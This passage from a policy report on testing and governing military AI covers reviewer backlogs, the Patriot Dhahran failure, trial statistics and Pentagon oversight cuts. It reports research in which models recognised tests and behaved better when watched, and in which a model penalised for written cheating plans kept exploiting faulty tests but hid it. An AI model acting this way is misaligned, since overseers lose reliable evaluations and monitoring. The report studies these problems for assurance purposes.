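Then an offensive raises the number of flags to 200 a day for ten days. Ten reviewers could check them all. Six fall behind by 80 a day and end the offensive with 800 unchecked targets. Ordinary days now take up all their time, so they never catch up. With seven reviewers, the backlog would reach 600 and take another 30 days to clear. In practice a commander would not wait, and the reviewers would shorten their checks.

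Reviewers also tend to be needed most when the software performs worst, because new decoys or a change in the weather produce more false flags for them to check. A manager who bases staff numbers on the software's performance in a good month will have too few reviewers when performance drops.

Armed forces have learned this with simpler technology. In early 2022 the United States was making about 14,000 155-millimetre artillery shells a month, which was plenty in peacetime. Ukraine at times fired several thousand in a day, and expanding production took years. The US Naval Academy had stopped teaching officers to navigate by the stars because satellite navigation worked better, but it resumed the lessons in 2015 because an enemy might disrupt the satellites.

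Spare capacity also ties up people and money that are needed elsewhere. A country short of soldiers can't leave four in ten analysts idle, and money spent on a second supplier can't be spent on drones. Spare capacity makes most sense where a shortage would do serious harm and take a long time to fix. An army may be able to rent more computing for unclassified work within hours, but training an experienced reviewer takes months or years. In quiet weeks, spare reviewers can label new footage, practise working without the software and go through old target records, including those for buildings next to military bases.

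## Testing a system before and after it is fielded

A force can cut testing, like spare capacity, and notice no difference until a war brings conditions nobody tested. Assurance is the evidence that a system will behave as required. Engineers have dependable ways to gather this evidence for conventional software, but much weaker ones for trained models.

### The clock error at Dhahran

Programmers check each piece of conventional military software against a written requirement, then combine the pieces and check them again. Developmental testers check whether the finished system meets its specification. Operational testers then have ordinary troops use it in realistic conditions to learn whether it will be useful in combat. *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, a fact sheet from the US watchdog group POGO, calls that last question especially important.

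GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traces a Patriot battery's failure to intercept a Scud at Dhahran in 1991 to a rounding error in its computer's timekeeping. The computer counted time in tenths of a second. To predict where a missile would appear next, it converted the count into seconds, and its 24-bit registers lost a little precision in the conversion. The error grew with running time. After 8 hours it was 0.03 seconds, which at a Scud's speed shifted the area the radar searched by 55 metres. After 100 hours it was 0.34 seconds, a shift of 687 metres. The radar was looking in the wrong place after about 20 hours, and the Dhahran battery had been running for more than 100.

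The designers had expected Patriot to defend against aircraft in Europe and to move every few hours, so a four-day run was outside its intended use. The first warning came on 11 February, when the Army learned from Israeli field recordings that accuracy fell after 8 hours. US commanders had such recorders too, but left them off for fear of causing a shutdown. The Army released corrected software on 16 February and on 21 February warned crews about "very long run times", without saying how long that was. Nobody had used the Israeli data to work out the 20-hour limit. Restarting the computer, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset the clock. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the Scud killed 28 soldiers.

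Once engineers had found the cause, they could calculate the error for any running time, and one correction worked for every battery.

### Why trained models are harder to test

As CNAS explains, a neural network's behaviour comes from as many as trillions of parameters acting together, so engineers can't trace a mistake to a single faulty line of code. If the drone unit's vehicle-spotter misses a truck in fog, they can't calculate how thick the fog must be before it misses the next one. They can retrain it on foggy footage, but that may change how it performs in snow, so they have to test everything again.

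The Pentagon has long rated new technology on a nine-step readiness scale, from basic principles to a system proven in operation. Browne and Bailey point out that an AI model could reach level 7, a prototype working in an operational environment, and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. The scale also doesn't measure the quality of that data.

General-purpose language models are even harder to test because they do so many different tasks. Kane and Chaudhry cite a 2025 benchmark on which leading models gave false answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions. Newer models may well do better, but such a wide range means that a good score on one task is weak evidence about another. Suppliers also keep replacing the models, so militaries can no longer test a system once and then use it for years.

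The Pentagon has adapted some of its testing methods. Under its 2024 manual for testing AI, described by Courtney, testers examine the model by itself, then inside the larger system, then in operational use. The government's test data must be independent of the contractor's training data, so that a model can't pass by memorising the answers.

### How many trials are enough

Suppose a system fails in a proportion p of trials. The chance that it gets through n independent trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers can rule out, with 95% confidence, any value of p that would make such a clean run less than 5% likely. The limit is where

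(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After 3,000 trials without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that the system fails less than once in 1,000 trials.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Trials a day if the model changes every 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 10 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1,000 |

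The Pentagon wants new models in use within 30 days of their public release. If a supplier released a model every month, testers running 100 trials a day would finish testing each one just as the next arrived. In May the Pentagon increased the number of frontier AI suppliers on its most secret networks from one to eight, according to Kane and Chaudhry. Testing one model from each supplier every month would take 800 trials a day.

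These figures assume no failures. With one failure, testers need about 4,700 trials in total to support the same claim. A strict test also delays some good systems through bad luck. A system that fails on average once in 10,000 trials, ten times better than required, still has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 3,000.

The trials must also be independent. If testers take 100 video frames from each of 30 flights, they have 3,000 frames, but the frames from one flight share the same weather, camera and road. In the worst case they count as only 30 trials, too few to rule out a failure rate of nearly 10%. A simulator can run thousands of varied flights overnight, and Browne and Bailey expect safety-critical systems to need that many, but the failure rate in the simulator may differ from the rate in real flights.

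Testers can save time when checking an update by running the old and new models on the same inputs. If their answers differ on 60 of 3,000 inputs, people need to examine only those 60. This catches faults the update introduced but not faults both models share.

Even 3,000 independent trials reveal little about how a system performs in a condition that was rare among them. Suppose the system never failed, but only six of the trials took place in heavy smoke. Those six can't rule out a 39% failure rate in smoke, and an enemy could lay smoke every day. Testers could run 3,000 trials in each of ten conditions, but the enemy would look for a condition they hadn't tested. Testing the system against people who are free to invent new tricks is more useful here. Such a test shows how long a determined opponent needs to find a weakness, though it doesn't produce a failure rate.

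### Models that recognise a test

An image detector responds to pixels, whether from a test or a battle, but a language model can also respond to signs that a scenario is artificial. CNAS reports that in some of Anthropic's 2025 tests for misaligned behaviour, Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated more than 80% of the time that it might be in a test, compared with less than 10% for its predecessor, Sonnet 4.

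A model may recognise a test without behaving differently because of it. But when Anthropic suppressed the parts of Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity associated with recognising tests, the model misbehaved more, which is fairly direct evidence that it had behaved well partly because it recognised that it was being tested.

The problem continued in 2026. Anthropic's February system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that the outside evaluator Apollo Research gave no formal assessment of the model's alignment. In early testing, the model had remarked so often that it was being tested that Apollo thought it could learn little without substantial further experiments. CNAS links the trend to developers' much heavier use of reinforcement learning, which seems to make models more alert to possible tests.

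A model's ability to recognise tests can have a large effect on the results. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of real tasks but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 80% of tests. Testers will measure a misbehaviour rate of 1%. If they count only the tests it mentions recognising in its output, they may also underestimate how many it recognises.

More realistic tests should help. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on conversations representative of real use and found that it sometimes made claims to users that its written reasoning contradicted, including invented citations. An army could build similar tests from old staff work on its secret networks, since this material is unlikely to be in public models' training data. Evaluators can also use Anthropic's method of suppressing a model's recognition that it is being tested, but only if they have access to the model's internals.

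A military model might also mistake a real crisis for an exercise, since armies hold exercises often. It could then recommend risks it would otherwise advise against. Drills designed to look exactly like war might make this mistake more likely.

### Why penalising bad reasoning can hide it

Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. These steps sometimes include a plan to cheat or deceive, which overseers then have a chance to catch. The obvious response is to penalise the model in training whenever such a plan appears.

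A model penalised for writing about cheating in its reasoning can avoid the penalty by no longer cheating or by cheating without writing about it. If cheating still earns a reward, the second may be easier to learn. In 2025, Bowen Baker, Joost Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI studied a model that exploited faulty coding tests. A second model that read its reasoning caught 95% of the cheating, compared with 60% for one that saw only its actions. When the researchers penalised the suspicious reasoning heavily, the model kept cheating but wrote much less that would reveal it.

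CNAS warns that if the Pentagon rejects models because their reasoning contains bad plans, suppliers will have an incentive to remove those plans from the reasoning without changing how the models behave. But a buyer can't ignore a model that plans to deceive its operators. Under a better contract, the buyer would judge the model on what it does, and the supplier would have to investigate any bad plans and disclose whether it had trained the model on the content of its reasoning.

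### Comparing forms of assurance

No single method covers all of these problems. The times in the table are rough estimates.

| Method | What it can show | What it can miss | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged release | How often the system fails in real work | Rare failures, and conditions the first users don't meet | Days to months per stage |
| Realistic test range | How it copes with an opponent who adapts | Anything the range fails to reproduce | Years to build, then weeks per system |
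| Outside evaluators | Faults the developer overlooked or played down | Faults in parts they can't access | Weeks, or months if they need clearances |
| Monitoring in use | Whether performance is getting worse | Errors nobody can confirm | Little delay before fielding, but continuing work after it |
| Written safety argument | Which claims lack evidence | False assumptions that everyone shares | Weeks to months, plus updates |
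| Several independent suppliers | Cases on which their models disagree | Errors their models have in common | Separate tests for each model |

Staged release gives a new model to a few users before the rest. Ten staff officers who each make 20 requests a day produce 3,000 real uses in 15 days. Before that, a force can run the model in the background on real inputs, with nobody acting on its output. Evidence from real use is probably the easiest to collect for office and planning software. It is less useful for weapons in peacetime, when there are no real attacks to observe.

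A test range lets engineers try a system against jamming, decoys and people acting as the enemy. CNAS wants the government to build AI test ranges that closely reproduce military networks and conditions, like the ranges that already exist for practising cyber attacks.

Outside evaluators have less reason than a developer to want a good result, and they can use questions the developer has never seen. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, a civilian agency, introduced a service in July that grades models on data the agency keeps private. The service covers only selected areas. CNAS recommends using several evaluators because two competent teams may get different behaviour out of the same model.

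Monitoring can find a fault that appears only after conditions change, as the Israeli recorders did. Suppose analysts check 50 flags a day from the vehicle-spotter and normally find that 6% are false. If the enemy's new decoys double that share, they will see about 30 false flags in five days instead of 15, which is probably enough to alert them. But they won't learn about trucks the software missed unless someone also checks a sample of the unflagged footage. The Pentagon's manual requires programme managers to detect and respond to such changes. Courtney wants automatic monitoring and quarterly reviews for the Pentagon's priority AI projects, because its monthly reports concentrate on new capabilities rather than older ones that may be getting worse.

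Developers use a written safety argument, or assurance case, to explain why a system is trustworthy enough for a particular use and to give evidence for each step. For the vehicle-spotter, they might argue that it is safe enough to recommend targets on one highway in daylight. They would then need to show that the test footage resembles the highway, that the labels are right, and that operators have time to check the flags. Because each claim is listed with its evidence, a reader can see at once if there is none for the claim about operators.

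Preparing a safety argument can also become a formality. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft with a recently completed safety case caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. An official review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found in 2009 that the safety case had missed the key dangers. Those who prepared it had widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

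The US military services also set different standards for the evidence. Courtney gives the example of an Air Force model that predicts faults in aircraft engines. If the Navy wanted to adapt it for ships' turbines, its testers would not even have to read the Air Force's assurance case, and would start again. A common standard would save months and would not necessarily make anyone less safe.

Buying models from several suppliers lets a military check one against another. If each of two models misses 1% of military trucks and their errors are independent, both miss only 1 truck in 10,000. In practice, some trucks are hard for any model to detect. If half of each model's misses are trucks that the other also misses, the joint rate is 1 in 200. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption of independence with 27 programs for deciding whether to launch an interceptor at a missile,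 each written separately to the same specification. In a million trials, the programs failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Language models trained on much of the same internet text may have even more in common than those programs did.

### What the United States has cut

Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983, after scandals over weapons including the M16 rifle. The services run most of the tests, and DOT&E checks whether those tests are adequate and reports to the defence secretary and Congress.

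In May 2025 Hegseth limited the Pentagon's independent test office to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) quotes the memo, which describes some of the office's work as redundant and an obstacle to deploying weapons quickly. Hegseth said the cuts would save $300 million a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025).

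GAO reviewed the result of the cuts a year later. A critical letter to Hegseth from members of Congress, published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), cites GAO's figures. Authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30, while programmes under oversight fell from 265 to 173. That left one civilian post for about every six programmes, compared with one for about every two before the cuts.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) acknowledges that the changes streamlined some processes. But remaining staff told GAO that they had more programmes to oversee, or programmes outside their expertise, and that they lost access to test data for about two months. One gap was in electronic warfare, which matters a great deal for drones. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) notes that GAO identified a greater risk of undetected faults but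 no confirmed case. The lack of confirmed cases is less reassuring than before, however, because fewer people are looking for faults.

Outsiders can also see less of DOT&E's work. By the end of July 2026, the Pentagon had removed DOT&E's unclassified annual reports from the office's website, according to the letter. Terrill (2026) reports in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* that the Pentagon says the cuts to the office save money, while critics expect costly mistakes. DOT&E's *2025 Annual Report* had called for "significant and sustained investments" in test facilities, including ones that can imitate enemies who use AI.

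DOT&E covers weapons in general. Officials told GAO that a Responsible AI Division within the Pentagon's digital and AI office was meant to build trust through testing and monitoring, and to remove policy barriers. The office overseeing responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

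### What the United States has ordered

In the annual defence act, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025), the U.S. Congress required the Pentagon to form a cross-department team by June 2026. The team must write a common framework for assessing AI models by June 2027, and the Pentagon must then assess its major AI systems by January 2028. The framework must include a way to use other agencies' assessments, which could save some repeated work.

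The timetable is slow compared with the pace of model releases. A supplier that releases a model every month would release about 24 between the passage of the act and the deadline for the assessments. The definition of a major system also requires at least 500 users a year, so a targeting tool used by 400 people would be exempt, however many strikes it supported.

In *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), the U.S. Congress created a committee of senior officials to prepare for AI more advanced than any that exists now. The committee must consider how commanders could override such systems and submit a report to Congress, with a public version, by 31 January 2027.

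The White House memorandum of June 2026 set shorter deadlines. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies had 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard methods for testing national security AI. A separate plan for computing facilities, due a month earlier, was to include an AI test range if Congress provided the money. The government does not appear to have published either the methods or the plan by early December, but the test methods may be classified.

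Kane and Chaudhry criticise the memorandum for naming no office responsible for assurance and directing no money to it. The memorandum does specify who must write the test methods, so the sharper criticism is that it doesn't identify who will have the staff to use them. They also report that the Pentagon missed its July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects. Those demonstrations could have provided evidence from near-operational conditions.

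Older policies also need work. In December 2025 GAO found that the Pentagon's test rules did not fully reflect good practice, such as involving testers early and testing repeatedly during development. *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities*, a Military.com article, reports that the Pentagon fully accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations and partly accepted five. According to the letter from members of Congress, the Pentagon had carried out none of them by August. GAO said the Pentagon planned to revise the rules by the end of 2026.

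Vincent (2026) reports in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* that in October senators from both parties proposed new reporting requirements for commercial frontier models already in use. These requirements would cover the period after fielding, which most existing deadlines do not.

### Britain's JSP 936

In November 2024, Britain's Ministry of Defence put its main requirements for AI in one directive, JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*. It covers a system's whole life, from planning and data collection to testing and use. Each major defence organisation must appoint a senior officer for responsible AI, and projects with greater ethical risks need approval at a higher level. The directive fits a long British practice of requiring written safety cases for military equipment.

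A British project team therefore has a clearer starting point than an American one, which has to combine Directive 3000.09, the 2024 test manual, the defence act and the White House memorandum. But JSP 936 is the ministry's own policy, so the ministry can change it without Parliament. Britain's Defence Safety Authority, which regulates military safety, is also part of the ministry. DOT&E has a stronger legal position because Congress requires it to exist and to report, but Hegseth still cut most of its staff.

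Neither JSP 936 nor any common US standard sets a maximum failure rate or a required number of successful trials for all military AI systems. A single number would make little sense for both repair schedules and missiles. But without any number, a project team under pressure can decide how much evidence is enough after seeing how much it has time to collect.

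## How defence organisations carry out their own AI policies

When a project team decides how much testing is enough, its decision depends partly on what its members stand to lose. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which a principal relies on an agent (here a person, not an AI agent) whose interests differ and whose work the principal can't fully observe. A defence secretary can sign a sensible policy and still get poor results, because the thousands of officials who have to carry it out have their own ratings, budgets and workloads to consider.

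### A manager judged on delivery dates

Suppose the manager of a targeting programme can deliver the software now or test it for another month. As in an earlier example, the extra month would cut the chance of a serious failure from 10% to 4%. The force would gain 12 from the lower risk and lose 5 from the extra month, so it should wait.

The manager's own losses are different. Suppose late delivery leads to a poor rating, a loss of 3 for the manager, and a serious failure would be a loss of 40 because it could end a career. Faults often take years to appear, and there is only a one in four chance that this one would appear before the manager moves to another post. The extra month therefore reduces the manager's expected loss from failure by 0.06 × 0.25 × 40 = 0.6 but adds a loss of 3 for lateness, so even an honest and competent manager has a reason to deliver now.

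Harsher punishment is a weak remedy, because the penalty for a failure would have to rise from 40 to 200 just for the manager to break even. Looking at this month's test results would probably work better, because superiors can do that while the manager is still in the job.

A tester may have the opposite bias. If superiors blame testers for failures but never for delays, a tester will ask for a second month of testing even when the delay would harm the force more than the extra testing would help it. So the organisation can move too fast or too slowly, depending on who makes the final decision.

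Budgets cause similar trouble. An office that gives its data to a central AI team has to clean the data first, and may then lose funding to the team's rival product. Staff also focus on what their superiors measure. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that when superiors can measure only some of a job's tasks, strong rewards for those tasks draw effort away from the rest. Superiors can easily measure whether a project meets its delivery date, but not whether staff prevented an accident by finding a fault in time.

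### What the January 2026 strategy rewards

Defence Secretary Hegseth set out the Department of War's AI strategy in a memorandum dated 9 January 2026. It created seven "pace-setting projects", including drone swarms, AI agents for battle management and the GenAI.mil website. Each has one accountable leader, who must show progress monthly to two of the Pentagon's most senior officials. Every service, combatant command and defence agency also had to name at least three projects of its own to follow the seven.

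| Instruction | What it encourages | What it may discourage |
|---|---|---|
| Report deployment speed every month | Finishing quickly | Reporting a fault that would cause delay |
| Deploy new models within 30 days of public release | Choosing suppliers whose models are easy to update | Asking for more time to test |
| Let a monthly board waive requirements not set by statute | Challenging outdated rules | Defending a useful rule that slows a project |
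| Rank the follow-on projects by speed and impact | Competition | Helping a rival project avoid a mistake |
| Justify any refusal to give the AI office data within seven days | Sharing data | Refusing for a good reason |
| Base future funding mainly on use and mission impact | Dropping tools that nobody uses | Limiting a tool to the tasks it does well |
| Review the funding of exercises that make no meaningful use of AI | Trying AI in exercises | Practising without it |

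Several of these instructions are reasonable ways to address a principal-agent problem. The seven-day rule puts the burden on the office guarding its data. The board gives someone a duty to consider the harm from delay, which mostly doesn't fall on testers.

Giving one official so much authority is a weakness. The under secretary for research and engineering receives the monthly progress reports, hears disputes over data and sets up the board that waives requirements. Since August 2025 the under secretary has also supervised the AI office, according to GAO. The head of that office used to report directly to the deputy secretary. The office includes the division for responsible AI, whose staff might have to advise a project to slow down.

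### The cost of buying slowly

Hegseth has a strong case for hurrying. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that the Pentagon's major weapon programmes now take more than 12 years on average to deliver a capability. A specification for AI software written 12 years ago would predate modern language models. Even Kane and Chaudhry, who think the Pentagon has far too little capacity to evaluate AI, write that the barriers it has removed should have gone long ago.

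But ordering people to hurry doesn't always work. In 2023 the previous administration launched Replicator, a programme to field "multiple thousands" of autonomous drones by August 2025. By then the Pentagon had fielded only hundreds, according to a Congressional Research Service review cited in WTMA's *Trump pushes massive drone surge despite Replicator issues* (2025).

According to GAO's assessment, one reason fast programmes stall is that they start with immature technology. The Pentagon's rapid route for prototypes and early fielding is supposed to take no more than five years. Of the 40 programmes that entered it between 2018 and 2025, 18 started with immature technology, and some programmes finished without producing anything that troops could use. These programmes are mostly for missiles, aircraft and vehicles, so the 12-year average and the failures are weak evidence of how long software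 should take. But they do show that a programme can start early without delivering early, and a monthly speed ranking could easily obscure that difference.

### What goes unmeasured

The January memorandum requires metrics for speed, use, mission impact and the "objectivity" of models. The public text doesn't require metrics for errors, near misses, or harm to civilians and friendly troops. "Mission impact" could cover some of these, but Hegseth left the AI office to define the term, and the classified annexes may cover more.

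Usage figures are the easiest to report. Potomac Officers Club's *Agent Network*, an article from a trade-events company, cites an unnamed source who said that staff had created over 100,000 AI agents within five weeks of getting a tool for building them. Nobody has published how many of those agents do useful work or how often they make mistakes. Since future funding depends mainly on use and impact, an office has a strong incentive to count even an agent that drafts one memo and is never used again.

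Suppose one project delivers in 30 days and its users later discover eight of its ten serious faults, while another delivers in 45 days and its users discover one of ten. Ranking by speed would put the first project on top. If projects were ranked by faults instead, a team could improve its score by making faults hard to report.

The Pentagon has known for some time that it lacked good performance measures. In November 2024 its inspector general's office (DoD OIG) told the AI office to publish a plan for developing measures tied to its strategic goals. The Pentagon supplied the plan, but it still had to develop the measures.

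### The July deadline

Kane and Chaudhry reported in August that the Pentagon had missed its July deadline for the seven projects' first demonstrations. The Pentagon had not commented on the projects' status by then, and no later public account appears to confirm or explain the delay.

Kane and Chaudhry are probably right about the seven projects as a whole, but some had produced results. GenAI.mil was in use before Hegseth signed the strategy. In January, troops in Florida sent four small drones, some carrying explosives, at a column of inflatable tanks, according to the Potomac Officers Club. The Pentagon scheduled a second swarm trial for June and picked 25 companies to take part.

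A missed deadline is also hard for outsiders to interpret without an explanation. The technology may not have worked, or someone may have insisted on more testing, which would be to the Pentagon's credit.

The Pentagon is also using deadlines to manage its newest organisation. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes an order to choose a commander by 7 January 2027 and begin operating by 1 October. Deadlines are a natural way to organise a new headquarters, but other evidence will be needed to show whether its drones work.

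### What the auditors found

GAO's October 2026 audit examined the 2022 plan for responsible AI, which divided the work into 64 lines of effort. Oliverio reports that 29 of them were still incomplete by April 2026. The AI office writes the guidance, and the services and agencies have to apply it to their own projects. Officials told GAO that the count of 378 AI uses was probably too low.

A working council is supposed to connect the two levels. It didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and it still has no charter setting out who does what or how often it should meet. Officials blamed other priorities, such as guidance on generative AI. Four parts of the Pentagon told GAO that during the gap they had run into problems that collaboration could have helped with. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a summary on a small website, adds that a Marine Corps respondent couldn't get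 the responsible-AI tools on classified systems, where much of the riskiest software runs.

The AI office thought it was unlikely to fill the seven vacant posts in its responsible-AI division while it was reorganising. If the division's three staff divided up the 378 uses and spent a week reviewing each, they would need about two and a half years. The services do most of this work, and the three aren't responsible for reviewing every use, but the estimate gives an idea of how little help they can offer.

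GAO also asked ten parts of the Pentagon about one AI project each. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) gives the results:

- Four respondents said that none of their project's requirements matched the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI.
- Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's output after deployment. The other seven said that someone would.
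- Six had identified risks in operational use, and four had not.
- Nine had at least begun to set up oversight bodies in their guidance, and seven had taken steps to set up oversight activities.

I expect a careful team to find risks in almost any targeting or surveillance tool. The four projects with no known risks may therefore deserve more attention than the six with known risks, although some of the ten were at an early stage.

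NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) quotes Alissa Czyz, who directed the audit, on why teams might treat the principles as optional: "It's a memo, right, at the end of the day". Hegseth's strategy is also a memo, but senior officials ask about it every month and attach money to it, whereas the council on responsible AI could stop meeting for most of a year.

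The audit can't show that the strategy made matters worse, because GAO ran its survey between June and August 2025, months before Hegseth signed the strategy, and ten projects are too few to represent 378. It does suggest that some projects were already not applying the earlier policy that covered them, which gave responsible AI much more prominence.

The Pentagon agreed to write a charter for the council and address the division's staffing, but NPR reports that it had done neither by 22 October. On 13 November, the Pentagon renamed the AI office the Super Intelligence Office. Existing programmes will continue, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the office has a new website and that experts have urged the Pentagon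 to share more of the information that the old office made public.

### Whether serious accidents are avoidable

Better incentives would make failures rarer, but scholars disagree about whether an organisation can avoid serious accidents altogether. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will eventually fail however well people run them. These systems are complex, so small faults combine in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, so one step follows another too quickly for anyone to intervene. Adding safety devices may not help, because they make the system more complex.

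Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, observed that aircraft carriers had surprisingly few serious accidents, even though they looked like the kind of system Perrow described. Their explanation, known as high-reliability theory, credits constant training, overlapping checks, deferring to whoever knows most regardless of rank, and candour. In one well-known story, a sailor on the carrier Carl Vinson reported losing a tool on the flight deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. Aircraft diverted to bases on land until the crew found the tool, which would have hurt the ship in a ranking by speed, but the next day the sailor received a formal commendation.

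The two theories each explain part of what happened over northern Iraq on 14 April 1994, when two US Air Force F-15s shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters and killed all 26 people on board. The helicopters were sending the wrong identification code for the area and using a different radio frequency from the fighters. They weren't on the F-15 pilots' flight schedule, and the pilots mistook them for Iraqi helicopters. The crew of a radar plane, whose job included preventing such mistakes, gave no warning. The encounter lasted about eight minutes.

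A joint rehearsal could have exposed the wrong code and the separate frequencies because both were long-standing habits, even though the case looks like Perrow's combination of small faults and too little time. In *Friendly Fire* (2000), Scott Snook, a US Army officer and scholar, called the process "practical drift". Each unit gradually replaces the written rules with habits that suit its own work, without realising that other units still count on the rules. After years of safe flying, nobody had much reason to check for such mismatches.

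Something similar may have happened before the strike on the school at Minab. Everyone could have followed a routine that made sense for their own job and still left the old record in place.

AI projects need a way to pass on what they learn from smaller failures. Responsible Statecraft reported that a software fault led to a collision between autonomous boats in a test off California, and that the Pentagon paused a contract worth nearly $20 million. Finding such a fault is a good use of a test if other projects hear about it. But Pentagon officials told GAO that they weren't prepared to contribute to a shared government collection of lessons from buying AI, because their policy didn't require anyone to gather those lessons.

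The US Navy has shown that an armed force can enforce its own safety rules. After the submarine Thresher sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard, the Navy created SUBSAFE, a programme that certifies the parts that keep water out and let a submarine surface. Programme managers control the schedule and the money, but separate engineers decide which designs are acceptable, and a third group checks compliance. Between 1915 and 1963, the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat. Since then it has lost one, the Scorpion, which did not have full SUBSAFE certification.

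Submarines improved in other ways over the same period, so the gains in safety weren't all due to SUBSAFE. It also depends on parts that stay the same for years, whereas an AI supplier may replace its model every month. Military AI programmes could still separate schedule from technical approval, as SUBSAFE does, but the Pentagon's current arrangement does the opposite. Perrow's theory also suggests loosening the coupling. For example, a force could update one command's model at a time so that a fault doesn't reach every headquarters on the same day.

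### Britain, Israel and China

Britain's single directive on military AI, JSP 936, should prevent some of the confusion that GAO found, but Britain has been slower to adopt the technology. The House of Commons Defence Committee reported in January 2025 that the Ministry of Defence still often treated AI as a novelty.

Safety rules also don't guarantee that concerns reach senior officials. In 2021 the British Army halted trials of Ajax, an armoured vehicle that was already years late, because noise and vibration were harming the soldiers inside. A ministry review that year found that staff had raised concerns well before the trials stopped. Ajax isn't an AI system, but it is a clear case of a programme's managers being under pressure from delays while other people suffered the consequences of failure.

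Israel keeps its developers unusually close to its users. Its intelligence units write many of their own tools, so an officer can complain directly to the programmer. This shortens the chain between principal and agent, but senior officers can still dismiss warnings. The New York Times reported that in July 2023 an analyst in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, warned that a Hamas exercise closely matched a plan for invading Israel. A colonel dismissed the scenario as imaginary, and Hamas attacked that October.

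China's military answers to the Communist Party, which worries about officers' loyalty and honesty as well as their competence. Li Shangfu ran the military's equipment department before becoming defence minister, and the party expelled him for corruption in 2024. If officials take bribes when they buy equipment, their test results are hard to trust. The military press has also complained for years that some commanders can't understand their superiors' intentions or make decisions for themselves. That gives Chinese leaders a reason to move decisions from officers to software, though they would still depend on officers to report honestly when the software fails.

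Chinese specialists also see some of these difficulties. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University reviewed dozens of Chinese journal articles for a 2024 study and found defence experts worried about poor data, inadequate testing and whether commanders could trust AI at all. China publishes nothing comparable to GAO's audit, so outsiders can't tell whether its testing offices are better staffed than the Pentagon's.

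## Who sets a model's limits, the supplier or the state

A defence ministry can change its own rules, but private companies train most of the language models it uses and have rules of their own. In 2026 the Pentagon had a dispute with Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, over two uses that Anthropic would not permit. They disagreed about whether a supplier may attach conditions to a model that the armed forces already depend on, and about what the government may do to a supplier that insists on them. Both sides accepted that the Pentagon could buy its AI elsewhere.

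### Where a limit can come from

Suppose the drone unit's headquarters uses a commercial language model, and an officer asks it to rank the next day's targets. At least five parties could prevent this.

| Who | How they can set a limit | How someone can remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Trains the model to refuse, or runs filters that block requests | The developer changes the model or filters, or an army that holds the model's parameters edits them |
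| Parties to the contract | Prohibit a use in writing | They renegotiate, or the customer breaks its promise |
| Integrator, such as Palantir | Decides which data and tools the model can reach | The integrator rewrites its software |
| Commanders | Forbid staff to use the model for certain tasks | They issue a new order |
| Lawmakers and officials | Prohibit a use by statute or policy | Congress amends the statute, or officials rewrite or reinterpret the policy |

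The officer gets the ranking only if nobody has blocked it. A general's order doesn't override a refusal the developer trained into the model, and an unlawful strike stays unlawful even if the model helps plan it.

Some of these limits depend only on the customer's promise to follow them. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the limits on two versions of Claude. In the commercial version, Anthropic combines training, filters that can intervene in real time, and a usage policy that customers agree to. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, has a monitor that records a risk score for each prompt but can't block anything, and Anthropic can't read the scores. Anthropic also had no technical way to enforce its usage policy on the Pentagon and couldn't directly see what the Pentagon did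 with the model.

The technical limits can also stop work that nobody meant to forbid. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix this.

### The two limits and the deadline

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

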